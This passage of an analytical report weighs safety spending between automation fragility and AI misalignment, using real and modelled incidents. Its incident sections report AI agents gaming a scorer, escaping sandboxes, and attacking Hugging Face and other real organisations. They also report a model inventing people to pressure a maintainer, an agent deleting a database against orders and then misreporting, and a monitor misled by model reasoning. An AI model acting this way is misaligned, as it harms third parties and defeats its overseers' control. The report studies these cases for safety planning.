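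An open release makes it difficult to change course. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and can stop a model within 35 seconds, because it runs its models on its own machines. Nobody can do that to a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government can relax restrictions on access later, but it cannot take back a release it has permitted. If powerful models stay with a few developers, inspectors can also watch all of them, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks misalignment is the main danger.

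Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restriction won't work for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. OpenAI, which sells closed models, wants international standards to cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such standards might reduce the danger, but they wouldn't make it possible to recall a model after release either.

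The evidence on shared errors somewhat weakens the argument for wide access, because twenty suppliers whose models fail on the same inputs offer less protection than twenty whose models fail independently. Wide access still seems the better choice for models that are clearly not dangerous, since nobody would need to recall them. A release is permanent, which seems a strong reason to wait for better evidence before releasing the most capable models. A grid company can avoid depending on one model by contracting with two suppliers and keeping its hand-written fallback, which doesn't require anyone to publish a dangerous model.

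### Can a company buy safety in pieces?

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, would object to choosing measures from a table by their individual ratings. In system safety, the approach she pioneered, safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machine, people and organisation. Dobbe applies seven lessons from her book *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, since parts that each meet their specification can still cause an accident in combination.

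In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Investigators found that the car's system was not designed to recognise a crossing lorry and could not do so, and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Either weakness might be acceptable without the other, so somebody testing them separately could miss the danger of combining them.

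Dobbe describes four things that any controller, human or machine, needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate model of it. The stuck sensor prevents the grid controller from observing the grid accurately. In the other version, the controller has the wrong goal, and its false reports prevent the engineers from seeing what is actually happening. An analyst who checked all four for both the controller and the engineers could find either fault without first deciding how much of the risk comes from AI.

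Buying measures separately also leads to poor budget decisions. A monitor prevents harm only if someone can act on its warnings, and a stop button is useful only if someone knows when to press it. An analyst who assesses each alone will reject both, although together they might be the best purchase available. Other measures interfere with each other. OpenAI advises developers not to let automatic graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, because the model could learn to hide from the monitors that read it. A team that bought better grading without consulting the monitoring team could ruin the monitoring.

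Leveson also warns that systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. If a budget pays for a safeguard but not for its upkeep, the safeguard will probably protect less each year.

In practice, the system view doesn't help a funder price measures, and it has no obvious stopping point. Dobbe himself says it would be naive to expect these methods to carry over to AI easily. Single measures have also worked well without such analysis, as the Therac-20's protective circuits did. A workable compromise is to compare packages of measures instead of individual ones, and to ask who would notice a failure under each package, who would act, and whether they would have time.

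### Safety cases

A safety case is an engineering document that presents a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and AI developers have recently begun to use it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think alignment researchers have borrowed too little from safety engineering in traditional industries. In those industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed are mostly arguments, made just before release, that tests have found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where engineering decisions made throughout development make an aircraft safe to fly, and test flights are only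 part of the evidence. They also object to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at the others. A case written at the end can become a document that justifies decisions the company has already made, which safety engineers call paper safety.

The criticism seems fair, but the comparison with aviation has limits. An aircraft engineer can explain why a wing will hold, but nobody can yet give a comparable explanation of why a trained model will stay honest. AI developers therefore have to rely on testing more than they would like.

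On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases that cover training itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three combined measures. Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating, containment should keep them away from outside systems, and live monitoring should pause a run before it causes harm. The guidelines also call for records that nobody can alter, and for work to stop if a model recognises too often that it is being tested. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

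This answers part of the criticism, because it begins before release and treats the three elements together. But the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and left out how OpenAI's staff and customers would use the finished model. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before public release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the September proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

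OpenAI relies heavily on containment during research, because it is less certain then that the model is aligned. Once people use the model for real work, it needs access to files, networks and other software, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A safety case for release therefore depends more on the claim that the model is aligned, which is the hardest to check, at the stage when a mistake could do the most harm.

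The power company can avoid some of that difficulty by stating the danger in physical terms. In its safety case, it might claim that no line will stay above its limit for more than a minute. The evidence would be a relay that the controller cannot influence, readings that reach the control room directly, and engineers with the authority and practice to take over. None of this evidence depends on the controller being honest. In writing the argument down, the company might also discover that the same technician calibrates the relay and the sensors. None of the purchases in the table would have removed that common cause of failure.

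## Which source of failure do recorded incidents point to?

The power company is an invented example, but recorded incidents give some idea of how each source of failure occurs in practice. Some are outages of ordinary automation and some are mistakes by AI agents. In a third group, all from 2026, agents broke through or ignored limits in pursuit of a goal.

### Outages without AI

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to its software on Windows computers around the world. The update referred to 21 fields of data, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read the wrong part of memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had gone down, and many needed repair by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct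 losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

The missing safeguard was staged deployment. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent this kind of update to everybody at once. It later added staged releases, a check on the number of fields, and controls that let customers delay an update.

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted Snapchat, several British banks and many other services for about 15 hours. AWS ran three copies of a program that kept the internet addresses of its database service up to date, so that losing one copy would do no harm. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing away old lists, then deleted that list and left the database service without an address. CyberCube,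 a firm that models cyber risk, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million.

The copies that AWS had added for safety interfered with each other, which is the kind of side effect Sagan warned about. AWS switched the program off worldwide until it could repair it. It also limited how quickly another automatic system could take equipment out of service. Neither the CrowdStrike program nor the AWS one had a goal of its own, and both failures resemble Knight Capital's runaway trading more than anything in the misalignment literature.

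### Agents that destroyed data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Nothing suggests that the agent had any goal other than building a working application. Lemkin's instruction relied on the agent to comply, whereas an interlock would have blocked its access to live data. Replit then added an interlock that automatically separates test databases from live ones, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

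The same month, Google's Gemini command-line agent made a simpler mistake. It tried to create a folder, did not detect that the command had failed, and moved a user's files to that location one by one, so each file overwrote the previous one.

People also cause data losses like these. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database because he was working on the wrong server, and GitLab lost about six hours of data because its backups did not work. The data loss in both agent cases therefore passes the replacement test, although the false report to Lemkin made his case worse.

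### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. The agents got past their containment barriers and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. They took four private code repositories and some internal data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

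No person told the agents to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already worked out the right flag by cheating. They reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

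METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents treated as a risk, so the attack gained them nothing.

On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score in ways that nobody at OpenAI intended. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is consistent with misalignment because misalignment requires no malice. Some agents gathered information for the others by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own task. But other agents read the board, wrote that the activity was unethical, and left.

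Several generic safeguards were missing. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It also ran the agents without the instructions and automatic reviews that its customers' agents have. In a later experiment, customer-style instructions and software cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of up to 100.

People also had chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI's technical report records that the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. These missed chances resemble Knight Capital's 97 unread emails.

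OpenAI then spent money on both kinds of measure. It tightened isolation, widened monitoring, and began to set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It locked away the model that had led the attack. It also changed its training to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

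### Anthropic's breaches and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and left an internet connection open by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

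The models in the first three cases behaved quite differently. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

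Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model went ahead much less often in reruns with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so its failure was closer to a reckless misunderstanding. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but this may have been luck, since it stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns from the same point.

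In July, Anthropic described all three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had reread the models' reasoning, run these experiments, and reclassified the incidents as misalignment. Anyone tallying incidents by cause would have had to reclassify three of them in about six weeks.

Anthropic's response was also mixed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. It added a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen and ends the task. It also asked its partners to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and the task has a solution. About 150 product engineers also moved to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort began in April, so it does not show how much work the July disclosures required.

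On the alignment side, Anthropic found that it had probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Its employees had found the version without them much more usable, but Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake and has expanded the exercises. It also found a weakness in one of its monitors, which would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. When the monitor wasn't shown that reasoning, it flagged about half.

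Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience, although no barrier was broken. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it had no monitor designed to watch the runs live. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to place malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it.

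The maintainer refused, and had the time to look at the code, the skill to judge it and the authority to reject it, which is more than most approvers of agents' requests have. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases. It is now investing in tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task is solvable as intended. These are all barriers or better test design, as expected from an organisation that does not train the models.

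### One incident, two causes

The 2026 cases needed both a gap in the barriers and a system that pressed on them.

| Incident | Would a sound barrier have prevented or limited it? | Did it need a system that pressed on the barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update | Yes | No |
| AWS outage | Yes | No |
| Replit deletion | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5 breach | Yes | Yes |
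| Opus 4.7 breach | Yes | Yes, though it misjudged what was in scope |
| Internal model's breach | Yes | Yes |
| AISI's ten runs | Yes, but AISI chose to leave the internet open | Yes |

Better barriers could arguably have prevented all eight incidents in the table, and better alignment could arguably have prevented five of them. Both claims can be true because the same incident can involve both kinds of failure. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and also that its models were misaligned. OpenAI similarly described its own case as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

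The double counting matters when someone adds up the benefits of separate measures. Suppose a barrier is open 10% of the time and a system presses on it in 20% of runs, independently. An incident then happens in 2% of runs. Halving either figure lowers this to 1%, so each measure alone removes one percentage point. Taking both measures lowers the rate to 0.5%, not to zero as adding their benefits would suggest. Assuming independence also understates the incident rate for a system that searches for open barriers, because it will press more often where it finds one.

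An ordinary fault can also disable a safeguard long before a model or a person tries to get past it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons. No AI caused the gap. If a model or a malicious user had exploited it, investigators could have blamed either the fault or whoever exploited it.

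Incident records would be more useful if they listed every measure that would have prevented the incident, instead of assigning it to one source. Anthropic's reruns are a good model. Anthropic changed one thing at a time, counted how often the attack still happened, and found that clearer limits would probably have stopped Opus 4.7 but might not have stopped Mythos 5.

### From incidents to catastrophes

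None of these events was the kind of catastrophe that worries people most, and drawing conclusions about such a catastrophe from them is difficult for several reasons.

Which incidents get recorded depends on who is looking. Millions of people notice when their computers stop working, but a model that oversteps in a private test may leave traces only in its developer's files. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that an April incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the cluster of cases in summer 2026 may partly reflect more searching. Searches are also least likely to find the best-concealed failures, so Anthropic's finding that its models never tried to conceal their actions is weaker evidence than it sounds.

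Publicity can also exaggerate the share of incidents caused by AI. An AI agent that deletes a database is more likely to make the news than an engineer who does the same.

Outside investigators help, but the terms they agree to can limit what they examine and publish. OpenAI did not pay METR for its investigation, though it supplied free computing credits, and it could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The agreed scope did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that in July, before agreeing to that scope, METR published a post calling for independent investigations that would also trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address it.

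The counts are small, and the rates depend heavily on the denominator. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or one in 12. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access, or one in 23,500. Its later, wider search covered 481 million records of all kinds and found seven such runs, or one in 69 million. AISI counted attempts while Anthropic counted actual break-ins, but most of the gap in rates comes from how many harmless records each search included.

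AISI's ten runs are not independent observations either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used. Nine of the ten came from the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one from the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests a real difference between the models, though some of the nine may have happened only because of the first.

We can infer little about the probability of a catastrophe from the fact that none has happened. If something has not happened in *n* years, and its rate has stayed constant, we can rule out at 95% confidence only rates above about 3/*n* a year. Fifty years of computer-controlled infrastructure without a global catastrophe would rule out a yearly risk above roughly 6%, which is too high a limit to be reassuring, and two years of capable agents would rule out almost nothing. The rate has not stayed constant either. OpenAI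 has locked away the model that led the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has replaced Mythos 5, so even a precise estimate of how those models behaved would describe systems that few people will use again.

A catastrophe might also come from a different process than the recorded incidents did. Arguments for an existential catastrophe usually involve an AI that pursues a lasting goal across many tasks, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its cases, and no coordination between agents. The Hugging Face attack comes somewhat closer, because some agents dropped their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group, though their goal was still to pass a test. These incidents are strong evidence that agents will do serious damage in pursuit of a trivial goal, but only weak evidence about how likely agents are to have larger goals.

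A smaller failure is easier to extrapolate from when its cause is ordinary. A faulty update that reached ten times as many computers would probably do at least ten times as much damage, through the same mechanism. CrowdStrike's update is therefore fairly direct evidence of the losses a worse one could cause, but not of whether such an outage could become a permanent, global disaster.

### Does the mix change as models improve?

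Even a perfect count of past incidents could mislead a funder if the share caused by each source of failure is changing. *Risk Decomposition*, an unsigned web page about delegating work to AI, divides harm into accidents, where a system fails at what its user wants, and defection, where it competently pursues something else. It argues that more capable systems have fewer accidents because they make fewer errors, but may defect more because they are better at deception and at pursuing wrong goals.

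The page also gives percentages, such as 40% accidents for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It presents them as highly uncertain estimates, with no supporting data. They add nothing to the argument, but the argument is worth testing.

A better agent would plausibly make fewer errors on a single task. For example, it would probably notice that it had failed to create a folder. But total losses also depend on how much work people give it. If errors per task fall tenfold while the number of tasks grows twentyfold, the total number of errors doubles. Staff may also give the agent access to more valuable data as they come to trust it, perhaps after a year without accidental deletions.

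Anthropic's attempts to reproduce its incidents in simulation offer some evidence on the second half. One scenario was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The other gave models ordinary programming work that they could finish only by testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox, a sealed computing environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
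|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, willingness to do harm did not consistently rise with capability, although it appears to in the first five figures. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the table, yet its rate was well below Mythos 5's in the first scenario, and it never tried to leave the sandbox in the second. Opus 5 also had much lower rates than Mythos 5 in both scenarios.

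Training seems to matter more. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and the other released models Anthropic tested never did. OpenAI's review of its own training also supports this, because it found that agents were increasingly rewarded for probing their surroundings during a run that contributed to the model behind the attack.

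These rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would give, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that the setting was fake. Recognising the test may have made some models look worse than they are, although it usually has the opposite effect.

The risk also depends on more than willingness. The expected harm from goal-directed failures is roughly the number of opportunities, times the chance that the system tries something harmful, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage if it does. In the hacking exercise, the chance of trying fell from 82% with Mythos 5 to 33% with Mythos 5.1, a factor of about 2.5. If the newer model could do three times as much damage in each attempt, its expected harm would still be higher. Longer tasks may also lead to more attempts,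 since OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason.

The claim therefore holds up better for the potential severity of goal-directed failures than for their frequency. Better training can apparently make them less frequent even as capability rises, but a developer may not use it, as Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5 showed. The power company could track the frequency of failures in its own controller by recording, for each new version, ordinary errors per thousand decisions and attempts to exceed the controller's limits. The count should include attempts that the relays blocked, which a record of blackouts alone would omit.

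## How should a budget be divided when the dominant source is unknown?

The incident record does not show whether automation fragility or AI-specific risk is the greater danger, and published advice on where to spend seems to conflict. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) compares two recommendations. The first is to prioritize research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The second is to spend first on narrow software and on "peripheral systems", the weapons, laboratories and infrastructure that any intelligence needs to do physical harm. Chin does not choose between them and recommends managing risk at every level, from the model to society as a whole. The two papers that make these recommendations disagree less than Chin's comparison suggests.

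### Two papers that seem to disagree

The superintelligence recommendation comes from *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016). The paper presents a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how smaller events combine into an accident. In this tree, a catastrophe occurs only if six conditions all hold: an AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, someone builds the AI that starts this process, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

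Barrett and Baum don't assign probabilities to these conditions. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.6%. At 80% each, it would be 26%. People who disagree moderately about every condition can therefore differ about seventeenfold on the overall risk, which helps explain why estimates of it vary so much.

They conclude only that the study of this risk "should be a significant research priority" and do not compare it with other risks. Their remedies include confinement, a barrier that limits what an AI can affect whatever its goals are. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument and still spend a good deal on barriers.

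*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) ranks the risks. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that an intelligence with no connection to the outside world can't hurt anyone. Its danger depends on what it can control, and people already control nuclear weapons and the means to engineer microbes. They also have what he calls savant software, such as pocket calculators and protein-folding programs, which far exceeds human ability in one or a few areas. A superintelligence would be one more actor able to end civilisation, alongside the people who already can.

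He calculates that if *N* people can each end civilisation with probability *P* a year, the median time until one of them does is about 0.69 / (*N* × *P*) years. For 3,000 molecular biologists, each with a one-in-a-million annual chance, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one biologist shortens it by 28 days, or by less than seven hours if there are 30,000 biologists.

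The small loss follows from assuming that the superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance a year of ending civilisation, which is equivalent to adding 50,000 biologists. He argues that a world with 50,000 such biologists is more likely than software that tries to kill everyone, and would come sooner. But if the world has only his original 3,000, this superintelligence would cut civilisation's median survival time from 231 years to about 13.

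Sotos gets a different answer when he uses a figure of 180,000 people, the number who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Civilisation's median survival time is then 3.8 years without the superintelligence and about 3 years with it. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because if it had been right since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until now. Sotos calls this part of his argument speculative.

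Sotos also points out that if people have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point to the risk. This is correct, but the superintelligence also limits the gain from removing the human threat. If it independently has a 50% chance of ending civilisation in the same period, civilisation survives with a probability of 0.5%. Removing only the superintelligence raises that to 1%, and removing only the human threat raises it to 50%. Once the human threat is gone, removing the superintelligence adds the other 50 points. The ceiling is therefore a reason to deal with the larger risk first, but not to ignore the smaller one afterwards.

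The main threat in his paper is people misusing biotechnology, not automation fragility or AI-specific risk, but his remedy is more relevant here. He would assume the worst about whoever or whatever is in control, and limit the damage that the systems under it can do. He cites the controls on American nuclear weapons as a success, and warns that food, water and energy systems are connected to the internet without similar protection. Such limits would restrain a grid controller with a stuck sensor as well as a dishonest one, so they are shared measures.

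He thinks they could work even against a superintelligence, because its plan might need physical things that take time to make, such as billions of doses of a virus. But his claim that an isolated intelligence is harmless holds only while it stays isolated, and OpenAI's agents got out of their isolation in July 2026.

The remaining disagreement is whether to spend money on shaping an AI's goals as well as on limiting what it can reach. The answer depends on how large each risk is, how effectively money reduces it, and how much others already spend on it.

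### A simple model of the split

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Residual risk, the risk that remains after the money has been spent, is

*h*F × *e*^(−*a*F × *x*F) + *h*A × *e*^(−*a*A × *x*A).

F stands for automation fragility and A for AI-specific risk. For each source, *h* is the initial risk (the probability of a catastrophe times what is at stake), *x* is the spending, and *a* is how fast spending reduces the risk. If *a* is 0.3, each unit of spending removes about 26% of the remaining risk. The first unit therefore removes the most risk, as it would if a company fixed its worst weakness first.

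Suppose the budget is 10 units and *a* is 0.3 for both sources. Fragility has a 40% chance of causing a loss of 5, so its initial risk is 2. AI-specific risk has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 80, so its initial risk is 4.

The best split equalises marginal returns, so that the next unit of spending would reduce risk by the same amount on either side. Otherwise, moving money to the side with the higher return would lower the total risk. The marginal return is *a* times the remaining risk, so when *a* is the same for both sources, the best split leaves equal risks. The first 2.3 units go to AI-specific measures, which brings that risk down from 4 to 2, equal to the risk from fragility. The other 7.7 units are divided equally. AI-specific measures therefore get about 6.2 units and measures against fragility get 3.8, which leaves a risk of 0.63 from each source and 1.26 in total.

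An even split would leave 1.34, only 6% worse. Spending everything on AI-specific measures would leave 2.20, and spending everything on fragility would leave 4.10. In this example, a funder loses far more by ignoring a source than by getting the proportions somewhat wrong.

The split also changes little when the estimates change. Each time one of the initial risks doubles, only about 1.2 units move towards it. The estimate for power-seeking AI, for instance, roughly doubled in about a year. Doubling the probability here from 5% to 10% would raise the AI-specific share from 6.2 units to 7.3, a much smaller change than the argument over the two figures might suggest.

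The model doesn't require knowing which source dominates, because only the average of *h*, the initial AI-specific risk, matters. If *h* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 7.5, its average is 4, and the best split is the same as if *h* were known to be 4.

### Why weaker measures can deserve more money

In this example, a little more of the budget should go to AI-specific measures if they turn out to work half as well.

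| How fast money reduces AI-specific risk (*a*A) | Units to AI-specific measures | Residual AI-specific risk | Total residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.9 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 1.47 | 2.21 |
| 0.05 | 5.4 | 3.05 | 3.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

This is because a weaker measure leaves more risk for the next unit to remove. After 6.2 units at the original rate, 16% of the AI-specific risk remains, and the next unit removes risk at a rate of 0.19. At half the rate, 40% remains, and the next unit removes risk at a rate of 0.24. With these numbers, the share peaks when *a*A is 0.15. Below that, the weakness of the measures matters more than the size of the remaining risk, so the share falls, eventually to almost nothing.

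Research that might not work at all calls for a different budget from research that works slowly. Suppose AI-specific research has a 50% chance of reducing risk at the original rate of 0.3 and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. On average, spending can then reduce only half the risk, so the funder should treat the initial risk as 2 instead of 4, and the best split is 5 units each. Alignment research may be closer to this case, since a technique that a deceptive model can get round might provide no protection however much developers spend on it. Anyone who calls alignment research "half as effective" as ordinary engineering should therefore say whether they mean that it works more slowly, which raises its share of the budget, or that it might fail completely, which lowers it.

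The smooth curve is also doubtful for strategic failures. A safeguard against a system that finds gaps may achieve little until it closes all of them. Suppose AI-specific measures have no effect below 8 units of spending, and at 8 units cut the risk from 4 to 0.5. With a budget of 10, the best plan is to spend 8 units on these measures and 2 on fragility, which leaves a risk of 1.60. A funder who followed marginal returns would never fund the measures, because the first unit would appear to be wasted. With a budget of 7, the measures would have no effect, so all the money should go to fragility. Funders should therefore check whether each share would be large enough to have an effect before they divide a budget finely.

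The model divides money between sources but does not replace the advice on how to spend each share. Golany and colleagues' argument for spreading protection across vulnerable sites still applies to the share spent against strategic failures.

### When should one source get everything?

When *a* is the same for both sources, spending the whole budget on one makes sense only if its initial risk is much larger than the other's. Ten units spent at a rate of 0.3 reduce a risk to about 5% of its original size. Moving some of that spending to the other source would therefore reduce total risk further, unless the other risk began at less than about a twentieth of the first. This threshold depends on the size of the budget.

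| Budget | Best split when the initial risks are 2 and 4 (fragility, AI-specific) | Ratio of initial risks above which one source gets everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.3 and 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.8 and 6.2 | 20 |
| 20 | 8.8 and 11.2 | About 400 |

A small charity and a national government can therefore agree on every risk estimate and still divide their money differently. If nobody else were spending, a charity with 2 units should put them all into AI-specific measures, because it can't lower AI risk enough for reducing fragility to become the better investment. The government has enough money to fund all the best opportunities in both areas.

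The threshold also helps explain why some people see no reason to pay for interlocks. If they count every future generation that an AI catastrophe would prevent from living, they might multiply its 5% probability by 1,000 instead of 80. Its initial risk is then 50, which is 25 times that of fragility, and AI-specific measures should get all of a budget of 10. People who reach that conclusion may agree with others about how likely the catastrophe is and differ mainly about how much it would matter. They must also assume that a failure of ordinary automation could not lead to the same permanent loss. If it had even a 0.5% chance of doing so, the initial risk of fragility would rise from 2 to 7, and the AI risk would be about 7 times as large instead of 25.

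### How good does a shared measure have to be?

So far each unit of spending has reduced only one risk. The power company could also spend on a measure that reduces more than one, such as a cap on how much power each of the controller's commands can redirect.

Suppose both residual risks equal *r* and both specialised measures work at rate *a*. The next unit spent on a specialised measure removes risk at a rate of *a* × *r*. If a shared measure is *k* times as effective against each source as the specialised one, the same unit removes risk at a rate of *k* × *a* × *r* from each, or 2 × *k* × *a* × *r* in total. The shared measure removes more risk if *k* is greater than one half.

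The following table applies this to the budget of 10 units, with initial risks of 2 and 4 and a rate of 0.3 for the specialised measures.

| Effectiveness of the shared measure against each source, relative to a specialised one | Shared | AI-specific | Fragility only | Total residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 1.26 |
| 60% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

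At 60%, nearly the whole budget goes to the shared measure, and a single unit goes to AI-specific spending, which addresses part of the difference between the two risks. Above two-thirds, every unit is best spent on the shared measure. In practice, further spending on a measure stops being useful sooner than this, because a company that caps the controller's commands too tightly can no longer run the grid.

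The one-half rule assumes that the two remaining risks are equal. If one is three times the other, and the specialised measures are equally effective, the shared measure must be more than three-quarters as effective as a specialised one to beat spending on the larger risk. A funder who thinks that AI-specific risk dominates, and that nobody has done much about it, should set a high standard for shared measures.

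A shared measure is often much better against one source than the other. If the funder has already found the best split between specialised measures, a shared measure is worth funding when its effectiveness relative to each specialised measure, summed over the two sources, exceeds one. A cap on commands that is 90% as good as a second sensor against faults and 20% as good as alignment research against misalignment would pass, at 1.1. But if the controller can get round the cap by sending many small commands, the 20% may be zero, and the cap would fail. The company would need to check this before paying for the cap.

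### The all-hazards model

In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (2009), Hausken, Bier and Zhuang found much the same rule in a model with a strategic opponent. The defender can buy protection against natural disasters alone, terrorism alone, or all hazards at once, and a terrorist chooses how hard to attack.

When all-hazards protection is cheap enough, the defender uses it alone against both threats. As its price rises, the defender adds whichever specialised kind is more cost-effective. The defender stops buying all-hazards protection once a unit costs more than one unit of each specialised kind combined. If each specialised kind costs £1 million a unit, that limit is £2 million.

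That agrees with the one-half rule. A measure that is half as effective per pound costs twice as much for the same protection, which is exactly the price at which Hausken and colleagues' defender stops buying. The agreement also holds when the specialised measures differ. If *s* is the rate at which the shared measure reduces each risk, the test of adding relative effectivenesses is

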